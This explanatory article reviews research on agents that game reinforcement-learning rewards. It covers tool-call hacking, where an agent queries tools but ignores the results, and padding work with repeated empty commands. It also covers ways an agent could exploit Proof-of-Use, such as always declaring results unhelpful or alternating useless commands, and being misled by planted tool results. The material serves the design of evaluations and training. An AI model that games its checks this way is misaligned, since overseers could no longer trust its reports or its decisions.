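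Blocking some of an agent's actions during training may affect what it learns, and older research gives mixed results. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained on a snake game with or without software that blocked dangerous moves. When they later played without the software, the agents that had trained with it made more unsafe moves than those that had not. This happened even when agents lost 100 points for each blocked move during training. The paper suggests that the penalty came too long before any collision for the agents to connect the two.

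*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found a more encouraging result in other simulated tasks. Some violations returned as the block was gradually removed, but far fewer than among agents that had never had one. The block had helped the agents trained with it reach rewards they would otherwise rarely have found. Neither study used language models, so a security team that plans to remove a block after training should first test the agent without it in a simulator.

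The team would also have to test whether the agent uses the results of its checks. If the block accepts any log query, the agent can get past it without using the results, just as it can with a gate that only requires it to look.

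## Experiments in which agents gather evidence and ignore it

According to the earlier calculations, an agent rewarded for investigating can earn most of the reward by reading the payroll server's logs and then isolating the server regardless of what is in them. Training may therefore teach the agent to do this. The most detailed work on this problem is on agents that search for documents to answer questions.

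### Tool-call hacking

*PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour *tool-call hacking*. The agent makes plausible tool calls that raise its reward but doesn't use what the tools return. The paper describes two signs of it: the agent relies on a narrow set of tools, and its reasoning doesn't depend on the text it retrieved. The paper's remedy is Proof-of-Use, or PoU.

The researchers looked for the first sign by retraining DeepResearcher, an agent that searches and browses the web, with a third tool that searches a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The reward depended only on the format and the answer. The table shows how each agent divided its tool calls.

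| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | not available | 11.6% |
| DeepResearcher+ (retrained with a third tool) | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| PoU | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% |

The browser opens pages that a search has found, so the retrained agent seems to have worked mostly from the short extracts in search results. That is weak evidence that it ignored what it read, since the extracts may have been enough for many questions. With the extra tool, the agent's score fell on one biomedical test (from 38.9 to 37.1) and rose slightly on another (from 42.1 to 42.4), although Ma and colleagues write that the tool made it notably worse on both.

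The second sign is more direct and comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues replaced tool results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it was looking for, while the PoU agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues write that this contrast held across questions, but they give one example and no counts. Zou and colleagues' test with patients who answered "Unknown" is better evidence of the same failure because it measured the loss of accuracy.

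### How Proof-of-Use rewards a response to evidence

In PoU, every tool returns a numbered list of passages or web pages. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the helpful items by number. The reward has three parts.

The citation reward is +1 for a valid declaration and −1 for an invalid one, averaged over the steps. A "helpful" verdict must cite at least one item from the list, and a "not helpful" verdict must cite none. An agent that answers without calling a tool gets 0.

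The second part tests whether the verdict depends on the text. The training software picks one validly cited step and records the probability the model gave to "helpful". If the model chose "helpful", the software replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability again. The reward is the size of the drop, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the model chose "not helpful", the software replaces one item with an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward is the size of the rise in the probability of "helpful".

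The third part scores the final answer. Half of this score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. For the other half, the language model GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer could reasonably follow from the cited text and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The total is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the attempt breaks the basic format. These weights are fixed, but the emphasis can shift from process to outcome during training. Once every attempt in a group has perfect citations, they all earn +1 for citations. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels that +1, so only the other two parts can then affect what the agent learns.

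Before this training, Ma and colleagues have the model imitate examples written by GPT-5, keeping only those with valid citations and 3 to 10 steps. The model therefore learns to declare and cite before it receives any reward for doing so.

### What the agent can earn without using the evidence

The next table applies the formula to a single question. It assumes that the judge gives 0 when the agent has cited nothing.

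| Behaviour | Citation | Response to altered text | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly from memory | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Search, call the results unhelpful, answer correctly from memory | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Search, call the results unhelpful, answer wrongly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Search, cite a supporting passage by habit, answer correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Search, cite a supporting passage because of its content, answer correctly | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

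Under PoU, a model that already knows the answer triples its reward by searching first. Even a wrong answer after a search earns twice as much as a correct answer without one. PoU therefore encourages needless checking. *Search-G1* avoids this by reducing the reward when the model could have answered from memory.

The test with altered text adds 0.23 to the total for an agent whose verdict on whether the text was helpful depends on what the text says. But no part of the reward depends on whether the final answer changes when the evidence is altered. If the payroll server's log confirms an intruder, an agent could earn the full reward for citing the log and isolating the server, even if it would have isolated the server anyway.

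The replacement text also makes the test easy, because a model can notice that a passage is about the wrong topic without understanding the facts in the original. A log that shows an intruder and a log that shows the server was not breached are about the same topic, so a model has to read more closely to tell them apart.

The invented passages are a bigger problem for security. They reward the agent for becoming more convinced by text that looks relevant but may be false, and attackers plant such text. In Barnes's simulator, the most effective injections resembled ordinary security advisories and log entries. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) changes only what an agent's tools return and describes how persistently misleading results can leave an agent doing worse than under a fallback condition. A designer adapting PoU for incident response should drop the invented passages, or reward the agent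 for resisting them when they come from an untrusted source.

### Whether Proof-of-Use improved the agent

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They tested it on 3,197 questions from those sets and five others. The table compares it with DeepResearcher, the strongest earlier agent on most of the tests. The judge's score is the percentage of answers that a language model accepted.

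| Question set | DeepResearcher: F1, judge | PoU: F1, judge |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in PoU's training) | 52.8, 64.3 | 53.0, 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (used in PoU's training) | 59.7, 66.6 | 67.8, 76.8 |
| Natural Questions | 39.6, 61.9 | 45.5, 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4, 85.0 | 77.6, 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1, 29.3 | 29.0, 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0, 72.8 | 69.5, 74.6 |
| PopQA | 48.5, 52.7 | 55.7, 61.2 |

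PoU had the highest judge's score on all seven sets and the highest F1 on four. The baselines included several other trained search agents. A language model also judged answers during PoU's training, so the agent may have learned to write answers that such judges accept.

PoU also had an extra tool and the examples from GPT-5, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. DeepResearcher+, which had the same extra tool, is a fairer comparison. On the two biomedical tests, where both agents received a search tool they had never used, PoU scored 45.6 to DeepResearcher+'s 37.1 on one and 48.7 to 42.4 on the other.

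Ma and colleagues also varied the reward. Altering the text at two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and raised final performance. When they removed the judge's comparison of the answer with the citations, training collapsed in its later stages. These results suggest that both the alterations and the comparison help the agent answer questions. They don't show how often the trained agent changes its answer when the evidence changes, which is the behaviour the method was designed to produce.

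### Citations as a new target

An agent can also game a reward for citations. Ma and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They use a judge to compare the answer with the evidence because an agent could raise a word-overlap score by copying, and they argue that altering the text stops the agent from pretending to read it. They acknowledge that the method relies on an outside judge. They don't discuss that an agent can earn the full citation reward at every step by always giving the verdict "not helpful".

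An agent can also cite more accurately than another while supporting a smaller share of its claims. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), 83.40% of one trained agent's citations supported the claims attached to them, compared with 81.19% for a rival method. But the agent supported 73.51% of its claims with citations, compared with 75.49% for the rival. Rewarding only citation accuracy may produce an agent that cites less.

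*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu et al., 2026) rewards an agent for what it learns from the evidence. Before the main training, a teacher model lists the facts each question requires. The agent earns credit for making a tool call to find one of those facts, and separate credit for stating the fact correctly after seeing the result. It loses reward for irrelevant calls and for searching for the same fact twice. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.55% on four search-heavy tests, compared with 58.12% for the best similar agent.

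For the payroll server, a required fact might be that nobody had logged in from outside the company. An agent that ran the query without reading the result would miss this reward. The outcome reward would still have to penalise isolating the server by mistake, because an agent could state the fact correctly, earn the credit and isolate the server anyway.

### Penalties for going through the motions

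Software agents have imitated careful work in a cruder way. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team from VeriCUA's and AMV-Guard's, trains agents to repair code and use a computer terminal. The agent first writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. Each stage has conditions written in the formal language Lean. Code checks some of them, and a language model judges the rest.

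One such condition requires repeated attempts to fix the problem and test it again. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. They respond with penalties for individual steps that match a list of empty behaviours:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running a command that does nothing or only waits
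- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step with no command before the final one
- repeating a command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing

A successful attempt starts with +1 and a failed one with −1. If its stage met its conditions, a step then gains 0.5 in a successful attempt or 0.2 in a failed one. Otherwise, it loses the same amount. If the step matches the list, its score drops to −1, unless it is already lower.

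A 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% of software problems before training. After 30 training steps, it solved 56.0% when trained with the penalties and 49.4% when trained without them. The agent trained without penalties made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with them, and its repeated commands rose 66.8% above the level before training. The test has 500 problems, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap in success rates, but another pair of training runs could produce a different gap. The agent trained without penalties improved by 5.4 points even though it padded its work, so a rising success rate doesn't rule out this kind of cheating.

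The agent can't gain reward from a penalty-only term because the term's highest value is zero. A bonus for each check can add up over many checks, but avoiding a penalty 20 times earns no more than avoiding it once. The penalties can still distort what the agent learns.

GRPO compares scores, so a step can benefit when another step is penalized. Suppose every attempt fails, and four steps in the same stage score −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −1, where the last score includes a penalty. The first three steps each get an advantage of +0.58, and the last gets −1.73. Training then makes the first three more likely, even if they are filler that the list doesn't cover. An agent could avoid several of the rules by alternating between two useless commands or making a trivial edit between tests.

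The rule against repeating a command is also based on the assumption that only the agent changes things. That is reasonable when an agent is repairing code alone. In a network under attack, the intruder changes things too, so a security designer would need to exempt repeated queries that return new entries.

Wang and colleagues apply the stage rewards and penalties only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In every other group, the agent learns from the outcome alone, so rerunning a test carries no penalty.

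They also measured how often the stage rewards were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 of them and found errors in 4.84%. The researchers checked 180 of its assessments, some of which covered other parts of the system, and found one mistake. An average error rate can understate the risk, though, because training can lead an agent towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

They instruct the judge not to accept a statement that tests passed as evidence that the tests ran, a rule that a security team could borrow. In their worked example, they also reject approvals that quote output from a later stage. Similarly, a log that the agent read after isolating the payroll server can't justify the isolation.

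### Asking the agent to prove that it succeeded

In *SmartSnap*, the agent has to prove that it finished a task by pointing to particular actions in its own record. A written summary of its work isn't enough. The verifier, another language model (DeepSeek-R1), sees those actions with their results and must assume that anything missing from this evidence didn't happen. It judges the evidence three times, and the agent succeeds if at least two judgments are favourable.

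If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take further actions to create some. After installing a browser extension, for example, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar. In the experiments, the agent received a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 for success. A penalty kept it to fewer than three pieces of evidence, partly to stop it from persuading the verifier through quantity alone. Agents submitted about 1.5 pieces on average.

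The researchers trained four models on 726 phone tasks and tested them on 138 others. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Model | Prompted only | Imitation without evidence | Imitation with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.07 | 20.28 | 23.91 | 31.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.32 | 20.28 | 30.15 | 30.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.14 | 19.56 | 26.81 | 36.23 |
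| Qwen3-32B | 18.12 | 22.46 | 28.98 | 34.78 |

All four models did better after imitating examples that included evidence than after imitating examples without it, although the two sets of examples also came from different models. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores by 0.28 to 9.42 points. The researchers didn't run reinforcement learning without the evidence requirement, so the reward for evidence may not have caused those gains. With 138 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

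A different model, GLM4, assigned the test scores after reading the full record of each attempt, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to choose flattering evidence.

SmartSnap's evidence shows that the agent completed the task. A screenshot of the disconnected payroll server would prove that the agent isolated it, but not that anyone had compromised it. If the designer asked for proof of compromise instead, the agent could submit two alarming log entries and leave out the maintenance record that explained them. This omission would look normal because the evidence is limited. The verifier would need the full record or, like VeriCUA's judge, a way to check the system itself.

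### Altering the log to see whether the decision changes

Suppose an agent reads the payroll server's log, finds signs of an intruder and isolates the server. To test whether the log affected that decision, a designer can restart the agent from just before it requested the log and substitute one that shows no signs of an intruder, keeping the alert and everything else the same. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the designer runs it many times with each version of the log.

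If the agent isolates the server in 95% of runs with the original log and 90% with the altered one, the log has little influence on the decision. If the second figure is 10%, the log has a strong influence. Two more versions make the result easier to interpret.

| What the agent sees | Agent that uses the log well | Agent that ignores it | Agent that believes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows an intruder | isolates | isolates | isolates |
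| Same log in different words | isolates | isolates | isolates |
| Log clears the server | leaves it connected | isolates | leaves it connected |
| Log shows an intruder, but an untrusted email says the server is clean | isolates | isolates | leaves it connected |

The reworded log shows whether the agent reacts to changes that don't matter. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reports a similar comparison for question answering, in which the trained agent responded correctly to 92.21% of paraphrases but only 69.36% of edits that changed the meaning. The untrusted email distinguishes an agent that uses evidence well from one that believes everything, which would otherwise pass.

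Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran a similar experiment with agents that issue refunds, send documents and update records. They tested three general-purpose models on 43 tasks and made one decisive record unavailable in each task. The agents acted much less often without that record, but the three models still went ahead in 23, 20 and 23 of the 43 tasks. In 65 of those 66 cases, the agent had queried the tool that should have held the missing record. A gate that only requires an agent to look before acting could have counted many of these as checked actions.

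DeepSeek-V4-Flash queried the affected tool more often when the record was missing (2.57 times per task, up from 1.12), but still acted in more than half of the tasks. Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

In 22 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also changed a record so that it ruled out the action, which is the closest match to a log that clears the server. The share of tasks in which the agents acted fell by 54.5 to 70 percentage points, so at most 30–45% of these tasks still ended in the action. The agents responded more to evidence against acting than to missing evidence, although 22 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

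Altering the log exposes both agents that check it only for show and agents that read it but misunderstand it, without distinguishing between them. Lin and colleagues similarly say of their results that querying a tool doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing.

An agent may also be right to isolate the server after reading a clean log if the alert is very likely to be real and the logs are unreliable, as in the earlier calculation. The designer should therefore use alerts for which a clean log ought to change the decision.

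The result is also harder to interpret if a second alert contradicts the altered log, because an agent that isolates the server may have weighed both. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines tests that feed false tool results to agents, records whether contrary evidence arrived before the agent first relied on the altered fact. Someone designing a security test could do the same, or change every related record so that the evidence stays consistent.

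The test may not need long incidents. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026), a test with five documents predicted how agents would decide after reading 45 different ones, although it missed some agents that the evidence could sway.

A designer could also train on pairs of incidents with the same alert, one with a compromised server and one with a clean server. With equal numbers of each and Barnes's original payoffs, an agent that reads the log and ignores it scores worse than one that isolates the server at once or one that acts on what the log shows, even with no reward for citations. The designer should keep some kinds of alteration out of training, because an agent could learn to recognise the familiar ones without learning to read the log.
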